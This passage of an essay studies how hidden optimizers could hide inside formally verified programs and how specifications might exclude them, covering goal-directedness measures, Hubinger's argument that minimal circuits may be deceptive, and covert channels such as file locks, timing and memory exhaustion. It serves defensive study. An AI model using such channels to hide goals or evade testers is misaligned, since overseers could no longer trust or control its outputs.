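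The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all five maze sizes that Majumdar and colleagues tried, the largest 63 cells wide. These strategies were also far simpler than cooperative ones. In a maze three cells wide and 20 high, the blocking controller had 64 internal states and took 21 seconds to compute, while a controller that let B finish its rounds had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. Choosing the smallest correct controller would therefore have meant choosing the blocking one. When they changed the rules so that B could move two cells at a time and jump over A, A could no longer block it, and the standard algorithm produced controllers that did the intended job.

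Their repair adds a requirement called non-conflictingness, under which B must always still have some way to fulfil the assumption. Parking on B's goal violates this immediately, because no later move of B's can then make the assumption true. With the new requirement, their algorithm returns the sensible strategy for the original maze. Its computing time grows at the same theoretical rate as before, but it ran about ten times slower on the original mazes.

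The specification language can't express non-conflictingness as another clause, because its clauses describe single runs. A single run doesn't show whether B was unable to reach its goal or merely didn't reach it, since that depends on what else B could have done.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that their repair guarantees that B has some way to reach its goals, but not that the real B can take it. If B must return to its lower goal to recharge its battery before continuing to the upper one, and A's strategy has blocked the way back, B is stuck. The engineer has again left the specification incomplete, this time by omitting B's need to recharge.

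### Whose aims these were

In all four cases, the program passes a check because the check tests the wrong thing or too little. For each program, researchers found a condition that it fails. Most of these conditions compare different runs, or compare what happened with what could have happened, whereas an ordinary postcondition applies to one run at a time.

The aim of each of these programs came from its designer. Jaeger and Hardin's developer, the surveillance agency and Thompson's attacker all decided what they wanted before writing any code, and most of the code carries out their instructions. The general attack on encryption comes closest to containing an embedded optimizer, since it tries random numbers until one suits the attacker. But the search is very small and uses a yes-or-no test that the attacker chose.

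The robot case differs from that of a dishonest author because nobody wanted B blocked. The synthesis tool searched for any strategy that made the formula true, and blocking B made it true, so the aim of blocking B came from the specification. The finished controller only follows the strategy it was given, like the table of routes found by an earlier search. This problem would also be easier to deal with than a dishonest author. Once the engineers correct the specification, blocking no longer helps to satisfy it, whereas Jaeger and Hardin's developer switched to the running time when prevented from using the order of the accounts.

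## Whether "contains no optimizer" can be defined and checked

The most direct way to keep hidden optimizers out of verified code would be to add the clause "the program contains no optimizer" to the specification. The author would then have to prove that clause along with the postcondition, but the clause must first be written in formal logic.

### What to forbid

A condition on inputs and outputs won't do, because it can't separate the route planner from the table of routes.

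Some problems have too many possible inputs for a table. Suppose the town has 300 streets and the user can report any combination of them as closed. There are 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, and a table would need a route for each combination and each pair of junctions. No computer could store that, so a program that answers all these questions correctly must work out routes as it runs. The user wanted this search, but the correct answers don't show whether the program also runs a second search for something else.

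The clause therefore has to describe the code or the steps the program goes through. A ban based on Hubinger and colleagues' definition would cover programs that people use because they search, including the route planner and even the program that returns the largest number in a list. A slightly broader reading would also ban constraint solvers, which people use to search for values that satisfy a set of conditions, for example to build a timetable without clashes.

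Refining the clause to allow a search only if its objective appears in the specification would reject some harmless solvers and still accept one that serves its author's private preference. A Sudoku solver may score the empty cells by how few digits still fit and fill the most constrained cell first. It would fail the test because the specification describes only the finished grid and doesn't include this score. The travelling-salesman solver that tries the tours beginning with D first would pass because it scores only the length of the tour.

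To separate harmless searches from harmful ones, the clause would need a criterion for what a program is aiming at. Researchers who study AI agents have tried to measure this, usually calling it goal-directedness.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. If the system is a "device", some rule maps its inputs to its outputs. If it is an "agent", it has a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. They give the two explanations equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes' rule:

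```
P(agent | behaviour) =
    P(behaviour | agent)
    / ( P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) )
```

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, while under the agent explanation it is trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation made its moves more than 100 million times as probable as the agent explanation did. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

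The method uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish a search from a lookup table that acts the same way. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and give the example of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its play well.

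A program that takes inputs and returns outputs fits this framework, but the investigator also has to supply a list of candidate goals and a model of how the outputs affect the world. If commissions are on the list, the method will detect the dishonest hotel program almost at once, because a program with an unrelated tie rule would hardly ever choose the most profitable of 3.8 × 10^41 orders. It can't detect a goal that nobody thought to list. In theory the list can include every computable goal, but no computer can carry out the resulting calculation.

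Past behaviour can also mislead. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, without aiming to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, therefore ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. If it goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

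```
0.75 × 0.9  +  0.25 × 0.1  =  0.70
```

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

This is similar to the test in which the shop in D closes while another opens in A. To apply it to code, a tester has to decide which of the program's outputs count as decisions and what those decisions affect. The tester then changes those effects, gives the program information about the change, and runs it again. Kenton and colleagues point out that such experiments can take little effort in software. Still, an untrusted author could write a program that pursues its goal only on certain rare inputs, and a tester who never tries those inputs would not detect the goal.

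By their definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, a fixed table of routes that all pass a certain shop is not an agent, even if the author chose every route for the shop's benefit. A finding that the program itself isn't an agent should therefore give little reassurance to a user who distrusts its author.

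MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given objective than by assuming that it chooses at random. Since the system may be more or less competent, the method considers every level of success it could have. For each level it constructs the most random behaviour that achieves it, and it then uses whichever level predicts the real choices best. For a single choice,

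```
MEG = max over levels of success of the average of
      log P(choice | objective, level)  -  log(1 / number of options)
```

Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choices has an average log probability of -0.50 and random guessing has -0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

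For the hotel offers, let the choice be which of the 120^20 permitted orders to return, and let the objective be the commission. A program that always returns the most profitable order scores log2(120^20), or 138 bits, provided no other order is equally profitable. This is the highest possible score, and it equals the full amount of choice the specification leaves to the program. Once the specification has a tie rule, only one order is permitted and every program scores 0, including one that still searches for the most profitable order but can't use the result. So MEG detects a search only if it influences the outcome.

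The score depends heavily on which variables the tester chooses. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of objectives is wide enough. But the score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the tester didn't measure. Goals that are easy to reach are hard to detect, because reaching them is weaker evidence of trying. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four in a grid world with a cliff, the score of an optimal policy for that goal fell. The tester must also be able to run alternative policies in the real environment or a simulation of it, so recordings of the program's past behaviour are not enough.

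Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also question whether any such measure can be objective. They replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse wherever it goes. Whether the mouse then counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the model is set up. They also ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

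They point out that all these approaches assume someone can list the possible goals. This is a serious objection to a clause that forbids hidden goals in general, because its author would have to prove the absence of every goal on a list that nobody can complete. It is less serious for a user with a specific worry. A travel site worried about commissions can name them without a complete theory of goals.

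Some newer work looks for signs of goals inside the system. Xu and Rivera, as described by Rajcic and Søgaard, train classifiers on the internal activations of neural networks to tell whether a network is goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a study of internal representations, on the grounds that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems get more capable. These methods are for neural networks, and ordinary code has no activations to classify. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who could reverse engineer a network's algorithm might be able to infer what it pursues. In an ordinary program, the algorithm can be read directly from the code, unless the author has disguised it.

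### Rice's theorem

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of an optimizer, Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, seems at first to rule out a tool that could correctly report whether any given program contains one. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states the theorem as follows: "Any nontrivial extensional property of TMs is undecidable." TMs are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. A property is extensional if two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

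"Returns the input list in sorted order" is extensional and nontrivial, so by Rice's theorem no tool can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to "contains no optimizer", which is not extensional because the planner and the table compute the same function and only one of them has the property. Non-extensional properties may be easy to decide, as with whether a program's text is longer than 1,000 lines, or they may not.

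Fox (2024) makes a similar point about AI systems in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. A 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem, that of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops. Fox argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. This leaves open whether a decision procedure exists for any particular trait.

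For hidden search, the halting problem gives a direct answer. Let M be any program that takes no input. Let the specification require the square of n, for any whole number n from zero up, and build the following program from M:

```
p_M(n):
  run M for n steps
  if M has halted by then:
      find the most profitable order of 100 hotel offers
      discard the result
  return n × n
```

Running M for n steps always finishes, and so does the search, so every program of this form returns n × n and meets the specification. If M halts after 1,000 steps, p_M searches on every input from 1,000 upwards, and if M never halts, p_M never searches. So p_M searches on some input exactly when M halts. A tool that could always determine whether a program ever searches would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. No such tool exists, even for programs already proven correct.

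For instance, M could go through the even numbers above 2 and halt when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since the 18th century, is that no such number exists. Determining whether this p_M ever searches would therefore settle the conjecture.

The construction needs inputs of unlimited size. If n can't exceed 2^64, one could in principle check p_M by running it on every input, although this would take far too long. A tool could also reject any program that contains a search routine, whether or not the routine ever runs. It would then reject every p_M, including the harmless ones. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, but the tool would still need a definition of "search routine" to recognize one.

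The user doesn't need a tool that decides the question for every program. Correctness is undecidable too, and formal verification handles this by requiring the author to supply a proof and rejecting any program without one. The same approach could work here. An honest author who has to compute squares would leave out M and the search, and could then easily prove that the program never searches. An author who delivers p_M instead would have to prove that M never halts, and if they succeed, the search never runs. The user will reject some harmless programs because nobody finds a proof for them, but can usually ask for a simpler program.

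The main obstacle is therefore formally stating what the author must prove, rather than undecidability. Attempts so far either exclude useful programs or miss the behaviour that worries the user. Proving that a program meets a badly chosen definition would be no better than proving a weak postcondition.

### The smallest program that does the job

Christiano's question about the smallest circuit suggests a way to write the clause without defining an optimizer. The user could require the smallest program that does the job, in the hope that parts that pursue goals of their own always take up extra space. Proving that this requirement excludes such parts would still take a definition of them, but the author of each program wouldn't have to use it.

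Christiano was thinking about how to select algorithms that predict well, and he stated the problem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. A circuit's size is roughly its number of gates. His intuition in *Open question* is that a daemon, a system with goals of its own, wastes gates working out whether solving the user's problem serves its goals. If the answer is always yes while it is doing its job, a smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and solve the problem directly. The smaller circuit would also be safer, because it would lack the reasoning that could lead to a different answer.

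The hotel program fits this intuition well. Estimating commissions takes gates that a circuit doesn't need if it only has to sort. Requiring the smallest circuit would also remove most of the author's freedom to choose outputs, because the order of tied offers would depend on what saves gates. Some choice may remain if several circuits tie for smallest. But this requirement wouldn't fix a mistaken specification. In the maze with two robots, the controller that blocked the other robot was far smaller than the one that cooperated.

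Christiano considered the lack of a clear definition of "daemon" the most serious difficulty. He also raised an objection based on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. The natural way to prove his conjecture is to give a procedure that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. If the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, no efficient procedure can do this. A smaller circuit might still exist, so the objection rules out the most obvious methods of proof but leaves the conjecture open. It also means that users who receive obfuscated code can't rely on any efficient tool to remove the unwanted part.

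For some tasks, the smallest circuit may pursue a goal more consistently than the task requires. Suppose the circuit must predict the moves of a skilled player who occasionally makes a random mistake, and some wrong predictions are allowed. Storing the mistakes would take extra gates, so the smallest circuit may implement the player's strategy and leave the mistakes out.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be dangerous. By a deceptive policy he means, roughly, one that does well at first and then fails in a harmful way under other conditions. His argument has four steps:

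1. Take a large set of tasks such as "classify this image on the basis of these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score on the whole set works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers, and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random.
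4. A circuit does well enough on the combined task exactly when it does well enough on average across the set. So the smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit as before, and it runs the deceptive policy whenever that one task comes up.

The requirement that the circuit be small applies to the part that learns, but that part does not have to search for small policies. Hubinger adds that the circuit is in a sense really trying to solve the task, since it searches for a policy that does so but finds a bad one.

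In the replies to *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, one reader correctly pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property, so the argument depends entirely on the first two steps. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said that the details about search were there to make the assumptions plausible.

Another reader doubted the first step, arguing that if the demand for efficiency removes unnecessary reasoning about goals, it should also remove the learning and put the finished policy directly into the circuit. A table of answers, or a set of rules for recognizing each task, might be more efficient than learning from scratch every time. Hubinger answered that this holds only while there are few tasks. A table grows with every task while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so learning eventually becomes more efficient.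 His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where a step-by-step search would surely beat a table of all such functions. The critic conceded this for infinitely many inputs but still expected good specialized rules to usually beat general learning. Later critics also disputed the first step, arguing that search is not the most efficient method for the tasks people actually give to neural networks.

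For verified code, the answer probably depends on the specification. A sorting program does not need to learn anything, so Hubinger's first assumption fails and Christiano's intuition seems sound. The assumption is much more plausible if the specification requires a program that learns to classify images from whatever examples it receives. The smallest such program may have to include a learning procedure, and limiting the program's size does not guarantee anything about the policies that procedure finds.

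Even where the smallest program would be safe, the user has to know that they have received it. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) reviews what is known about the minimum circuit size problem. The problem is to decide whether a function with a single output bit, given as a full table of its values, has a circuit of at most a given size. A fast algorithm for this would rule out cryptographically secure one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse), which much of modern cryptography relies on. Many of the known hardness results also apply to the approximate task of separating functions with very small circuits from functions that need very large ones. So it may not help to settle for a program that is close to the smallest.

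The table is too large to construct for most programs. A circuit that sorts 100 prices of 32 bits each has 3,200 input bits, so the table for one of its output bits has 2^3200 rows, or about 10^963.

Requiring the author to supply a proof is less promising here than it was for hidden search. The author can prove that a small circuit exists by presenting one, but proving that no smaller circuit exists requires ruling out every smaller circuit, and nobody knows how to do this in general with a short proof. An author can much more easily prove that a program stays within a stated limit on size or running time, but that limit may leave room for a search.

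## Specifications that limit outputs, effects and resources

A formal specification can restrict what a hidden optimizer would need without defining an optimizer or mentioning search. A hidden search serves its author only if its result affects something outside the program, and a substantial search needs time, memory and information. A program that meets the specification might still contain an optimizer, but if the optimizer's results affect nothing outside the program, it does little harm beyond the electricity it uses.

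The tie rule for the hotel offers allows only one correct output for each input, so the list cannot carry the result of a hidden search. Suppose the travel site runs the verified program as a sorting service and calls it a million times a day. The site can add clauses to close other routes, such as files, network connections and running time.

### No effects and no memory

If F is the list of what a program may change, its frame condition is

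```
for every location l that existed before the call and is not in F:
  value of l after the call  =  value of l before the call
```

For the sorting service, F can be empty, because the program can return a new list and leave the old one alone. Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026), in *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits*, proved a condition of this kind for a parallel program that computes the running totals of an array. They showed that the call leaves the original array unchanged and puts the totals in a new one. They used separation logic, in which the precondition must cover all the existing memory that the program touches, so whatever was true of the rest of memory before the call is still true afterwards.

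The formula above compares only the beginning and the end of a call. Like Jaeger and Hardin's airlock, a program could make a forbidden change and undo it before finishing, and another program running at the same time might notice. To exclude this, the clause has to apply to every step. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a run as a sequence of states. One of their examples is the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading a file:

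```
for every run t there are no steps i < j such that
  t[i] reads a file  and  t[j] writes to the network
```

The sorting service needs neither files nor a network, so its clause can be simpler: no run uses a file, sends a message or starts another program. Programmers call a function pure if it has no such effects and its result depends only on its arguments. In Lean, a function's type shows whether it can perform input or output. An ordinary function from lists to lists therefore can't open a file unless its author has used one of the language's unsafe features.

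A pure function also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, made this his first requirement for running an untrusted program on confidential data, because a program with a memory could store the data and return them when its owner next calls it. An ALGOL procedure was memoryless if it used no global variables and had none of its own that survived between calls. Lampson also observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

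### Confinement

Many useful programs can't be pure, because they need a file, a database or another program. Confinement limits such a program to the resources that its caller hands it. Clarkson and Schneider's formula for access control expresses this, in simplified form, as

```
for every run t and every step i:
  rights that step i requires  ⊆  rights the program holds before step i
```

Necula and Lee's packet filters came with proofs that they accessed only the memory they were allowed to use. Capability-safe languages such as E build limits on other resources, such as files, into the language. A program can use a file only if somebody has passed it a reference to that file, and no command opens files by name. The user only has to check what the caller passes to a program to find out what it can reach.

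The rule does not restrict how the program uses the rights it has. Lampson gives an example in which permission to read a file is enough to send a message. Suppose the operating system prevents anyone from writing to a file while somebody else has it open. The confined program opens the file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. Its accomplice outside tries to open the same file for writing and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files show when a bit is ready and when the accomplice has read it, so the pair can transmit a message of any length.

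His list of channels also includes the bill for the service, a copy of which goes to the service's owner, and the load on the computer, which a confined program can vary by alternating between calculation and disk access. The load channel is noisy and may be slow, but with a suitable code it can transmit reliably as long as the program has some effect on the load.

Lampson's strictest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical because it rules out even harmless-looking calls to the operating system, which can leak information. It is practical for the sorting service, which can rearrange 100 records without calling another program. But the operating system still interrupts the service and moves its data in and out of memory, and other programs may be able to observe this.

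For programs that do need help, he proposed three weaker rules:

- *Transitivity.* If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too.
- *Masking.* The caller determines everything that the program puts into a channel an outsider can see. The customer would compute the bill from a published price formula, for example, and the service could only accept or refuse it.
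- *Enforcement.* The operating system makes the program's visible behaviour match what the caller determined, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses.

Enforcement may be expensive, so Lampson's cheaper alternative is to accept some leakage and limit how many bits can get through.

### Noninterference

Confinement limits what a program can reach, but others may still learn about its data from how it handles them. Suppose each hotel record contains a floor price, the lowest price the hotel would accept, which the site wants to hide from competitors. If the site can remove the floor prices before each call, it should, and no proof is needed. But suppose the records have to stay whole.

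Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, under which secret data can't affect what an observer sees, in 1982. As Purdue University's *Noninterference* explains, they described a system as a machine with states, operations and outputs, and kept this description separate from the security policy that the system has to meet. Clarkson and Schneider formalize the policy for deterministic systems:

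```
for every run t of the system there is a run t' of the system such that
  t' contains no secret inputs, and
  the observer sees the same events in t' as in t
```

So one could delete everything that the users with secret access did, and the observer wouldn't notice. The floor prices can vary but can't simply be deleted, and a related condition called observational determinism fits them better:

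```
for all runs t and t':
  if t and t' start in states that look the same to the observer,
  then t and t' look the same to the observer throughout
```

These conditions compare runs because a leak isn't visible in any single run. Suppose the service takes 9 milliseconds to sort a list. If it would take the same time for those hotels and prices whatever the floor prices were, an observer who times it learns nothing about the floor prices. If some floor prices would make it take 12 milliseconds, the observer can rule those out. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on individual runs a trace property, and a condition on the set of all a system's runs a hyperproperty. Noninterference is a hyperproperty that can't be expressed as a trace property.

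An ordinary verifier can still check it by self-composition. The user joins the program to a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name, then proves as a postcondition that if the public variables of the two copies agree at the start, they agree at the end, whatever the secret ones contained. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if at most k finite runs are always enough to expose a violation of a condition, the condition is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. For observational determinism, k is two.

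Observational determinism also survives refinement. If a set of runs satisfies it, every subset does too, so a programmer can't break it by settling choices that the specification left open. Generalized noninterference, a version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, lacks this property and is therefore vulnerable to the refinement paradox.

Noninterference can't detect anything that an untrusted author wrote into the program itself, because it compares runs of the same program. If the commission rates arrive as an input and the site classes them as secret, noninterference prevents them from affecting the order of the offers. But if the author copies the rates into the code, they are identical in every run, and the program can use them in any way without violating the condition. The tie rule covers this case because it fixes the order whatever the program contains.

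The person who writes the condition also has to decide what the observer can see. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, use a leakage trace. It records every memory address that the program reads or writes and the outcome of every branch, but not the values in memory. Programmers call code "constant-time" if secrets don't affect this trace, even though its running time may vary with public data. For the sorting service the condition is

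```
there is a function f such that, for every list x of offers:
  leakage trace of the run on x  =  f(x without the floor prices)
```

The function f comes first in this formula, so it has to be the same for all floor prices. If the author could choose a new f for each list, every program would pass, because f could be whatever trace the program produced. Sharing one f among all runs also lets the proof deal with one run at a time instead of comparing pairs of runs.

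Conoly and colleagues used conditions of this form to prove that core cryptographic routines leak no secrets, and the proofs extend to the RISC-V machine code. They left the processor hardware to future work. Deciding what may leak takes some thought. In one of their smaller examples, a login program has to do different things depending on whether the password is right, so its trace can't be independent of the password. The correct condition allows the trace to depend only on the username and on whether the attempt matched.

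### Limits on time and memory

The clauses so far keep the result of a hidden search from getting out. A bound on running time limits how much searching can happen. The standard way to prove such a bound uses time credits, which exist only in the proof. Each step of the program uses up one credit, and no rule of the logic creates new ones. If the proof starts with 1,000 credits and reaches the end of the program, no run can take more than 1,000 steps. *Verifying Asymptotic Time Complexity of Imperative Programs in Isabelle* (2018) used time credits to prove that a merge sort program runs within a stated time.

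Merge sort is stable, so it suits the hotel offers. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, which takes at most 573 comparisons for 100 offers. Any method that works by comparing prices needs at least 525 in the worst case. A limit of 573 comparisons therefore rules out the program that compares 2,400 orders by their commissions.

But the bound might leave room for a more efficient search. When the offers arrive already in order of price, merge sort needs only 316 comparisons, which leaves 257 unused. If higher places always bring more bookings, the program can use these to find the most profitable order by sorting each group of five by commission rate, which takes seven comparisons per group, or 140 in all. So a resource bound limits the size of a hidden search but doesn't rule one out.

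A resource bound limits only the work it counts. In Moine and colleagues' language, it counts how many times a run executes a special instruction called "tick", which has no other effect. For example, if a sorting program has a tick only after each comparison, the bound doesn't cover any other work. This is a sensible way to analyse a program whose author is trusted. If the author is untrusted, the user or the checker should place the ticks, and should include one in every loop and every recursive call.

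Many published bounds are asymptotic. They state that the number of steps grows in proportion to an expression such as n log n, but don't specify the constant of proportionality. With a constant of 1,000, a program that sorts 100 offers may take 664,000 steps. A user who wants to exclude hidden search should therefore ask for a numerical limit on the steps.

On a parallel computer, a program can meet a limit on elapsed time and still do a large amount of computation, which a limit on total work would prevent. Moine and colleagues prove separate bounds for the work, which is the total number of ticks, and the span, which is the largest number of ticks that must happen one after another. In their specification of a parallel loop over 1,024 items, the loop itself adds 1,023 ticks to the work but only 10 to the span. If each item were a separate search of 1,000 steps, the span would be about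 1,010 and the work more than a million.

The biggest weakness of a time bound is that it applies to each call separately. Suppose the bound leaves 1,000 spare steps per call, and the program can keep a file. On each call it sorts the offers, reads from the file how far its search has got, continues the search for 1,000 steps, saves its progress and returns the list. Every call meets the bound, but after a million calls the search has taken a billion steps. *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic* (2011) develops a kind of bound that deliberately permits such saving by letting a data structure store unused credits for later operations. This describes the average resource use of many ordinary programs more accurately, but it would also let a program with a hidden search save up credits for a long run.

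Without memory between calls, each search has to start over and can never get further than 1,000 steps. Requiring unique outputs helps here too, because the tie rule stops a program from storing information in the order of ties. Without that rule, if the site stores the sorted lists and passes them back to the service later, a program could save 138 bits on every page and read them in a later call.

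Gómez-Londoño, Åman Pohjola and colleagues (2020), in *Do You Have Space for Dessert?*, proved bounds on memory for programs compiled with CakeML. The compiler's original theorem allows the machine code either to behave like the source program or to stop early because it has run out of memory:

```
behaviours of machine code
    ⊆  behaviours of source program, plus stopping early
```

This exception would be useful to a dishonest author, who could write a program that deliberately fills its memory whenever a secret condition holds and so signals the secret by stopping. If the author also proves that the program never needs more than a given amount of memory, the theorem becomes an equation:

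```
behaviours of machine code  =  behaviours of source program
```

A compiled program requests all its memory at the start and can't take more from the machine later. The memory bound doesn't cover code in other languages that the program calls. Gómez-Londoño and colleagues proved bounds only for a few sample programs, and the person writing the proof has to reason about the compiler's intermediate form of the program rather than its source code. They left making these proofs easier to write to later work.

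Some languages guarantee that every program terminates, and computer scientists call these total. Rocq, for example, accepts a recursive function only if it can establish that the recursion comes to an end. The formal statement is

```
for every input x there is a number n such that
  the program halts on x within n steps
```

This excludes an endless search but sets no limit on n. The Ackermann function always terminates and is easy to define in Rocq, but its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A program that counted up to that value would run for far longer than the age of the universe. A service also has to keep running as long as requests arrive, so it usually has an endless outer loop that calls a terminating function for each request. The user writes this loop or at least reads it.

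### The tightened specification

The complete specification for the sorting service might look like this, where the user fills in N and M:

```
there is a function f such that, for every list x of 100 offers:
  result    the output is in order of price, and for every price k:
            filter (price = k) output  =  filter (price = k) x
  effects   no step uses a file, a network or another program
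  state     nothing remains after the call except the output
  leakage   leakage trace  =  f(x without the floor prices)
  time      at most 573 comparisons and N steps altogether
  memory    at most M bytes, all of them assigned before the start
```

A program that meets this specification could still use its spare steps to search for the most profitable order of the offers. But the result clause determines the list the program returns, the effects clause rules out files and messages, and the search result disappears when the call ends.

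Within the mathematical model of the computer, the program's only remaining way to act on the result is through the time and memory it uses. The time clause limits how much information these can convey. If a call may take anything from 1 to 1,000 steps, its running time can carry at most log2(1000), or about 10, bits, which still adds up to about 10 million bits over a million calls. The leakage clause prevents these bits from depending on the floor prices, although they could depend on the hotels' names and prices or on anything in the code. Silva, Barbosa and Florido (2022), in *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds*, describe a proof system for exact running times as well as upper limits. A clause that requires exactly N steps for every list would prevent the program from varying its running time, but the program could still use those steps to run a search.

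The program's other effects fall outside the model. A talk by Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte (2018), *Provably secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, lists light, heat, sound, power consumption, the memory cache and the branch predictor (the part of a processor that guesses which way the next branch will go) among the channels through which a running program leaks information. A specification can cover some of these channels if somebody adds them to the model. The leakage trace, for example, adds the addresses and branches that affect the cache. A pure function with a unique output, a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory has only physical side channels left. To exploit them, the author would need an accomplice who can measure the machine, or at least run a program on it.

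### Tasks without a single right answer

People would rather use an untrusted AI for tasks such as compiling a large program into fast machine code, planning deliveries or designing a bridge than for sorting hotel offers, which they can do without it. These tasks have many acceptable answers. In principle, a user could make the answer unique by asking for the fastest correct machine code, with ties broken alphabetically, but in general nobody can compute that answer, let alone prove that a program returns it. The specification therefore has to permit many outputs, and the program's author can again choose freely among them.

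The 2026 essay that described the leaky email server and the self-compiling compiler proposes a compromise. The user defines a menu of deterministic behaviours, each of them safe, and the system picks one and keeps to it. An ordinary loose specification and a menu differ in where the choice comes:

```
loose:  for every input x:  p(x) is one of the permitted outputs for x
menu:   there is one f on the menu such that, for every input x:
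          p(x) = f(public part of x)
```

Under the loose specification, the program can make a new choice on every call, using any information available to it. Under the menu, the author chooses once, before the first input arrives. In the hotel example, if the site accepts eight tie rules, such as alphabetical order, distance from the centre or the order of the input, the author has log2(8) = 3 bits of choice in total, however often the site calls the program. Without a tie rule, the author has 138 bits on every call, or 138 million bits in a million calls.

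Conoly and colleagues had already applied the idea to timing leaks. The source language lets the compiler choose the address of a program's temporary storage so that compilers can improve. But an observer may learn the address, since the leakage trace records every address the program uses. A compiler with complete freedom could therefore choose addresses that reveal a password. Specifying each address exactly would prevent this but also rule out most optimization.

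In their solution, a fixed function chooses the addresses, and this function need not be known outside the compiler. Its only input is the leakage trace so far, so an address can depend on anything an observer could already have learned, but not on a secret. They proved that all six phases of a compiler for Bedrock2, a C-like language, preserve this guarantee.

In their first attempt, they forgot to record the chosen addresses in the trace. If a program asked for storage twice in a row, the function received the same trace both times, so it had to return the same address. They had accidentally specified a language in which consecutive requests always get the same place in memory. They made this mistake even though they were experts, had no intent to deceive, and were writing about a small language.

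So most of the work is writing the menu, and the user or somebody the user trusts has to do it. Conoly and colleagues stress that the inputs allowed to influence each choice depend on the program. In their compiler, for instance, an address may depend on almost nothing, but the old contents of newly assigned memory may depend on anything, and the programmer is responsible for not revealing them.

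A menu that permits too many tie rules allows the embedded optimizer again. Suppose the site accepts any tie rule that is a fixed function of the hotels' names and prices. This protects the floor prices, just as Jaeger and Hardin's requirement of a fixed order kept passwords out of the list of accounts. But one function on this menu puts the hotels that pay the author first, and the author has to choose it only once to benefit on every call. Each function on the menu therefore has to be acceptable in itself, even if somebody with bad intentions picks the one they like best.

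People can state when a compiler's behaviour is acceptable. The machine code must do what the source program does and leak no more. The essay's more ambitious example is a system that designs factories and may choose from a menu of functions that all respect human rights. The essay assumes that we somehow know they do, but no one has a formal definition with which to prove it. The essay offers the menu as a principle that deserves more research, which seems fair, but for the tasks where people would most like to use it, they lack the specification needed to define the menu.

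### When the output is a program or a plan

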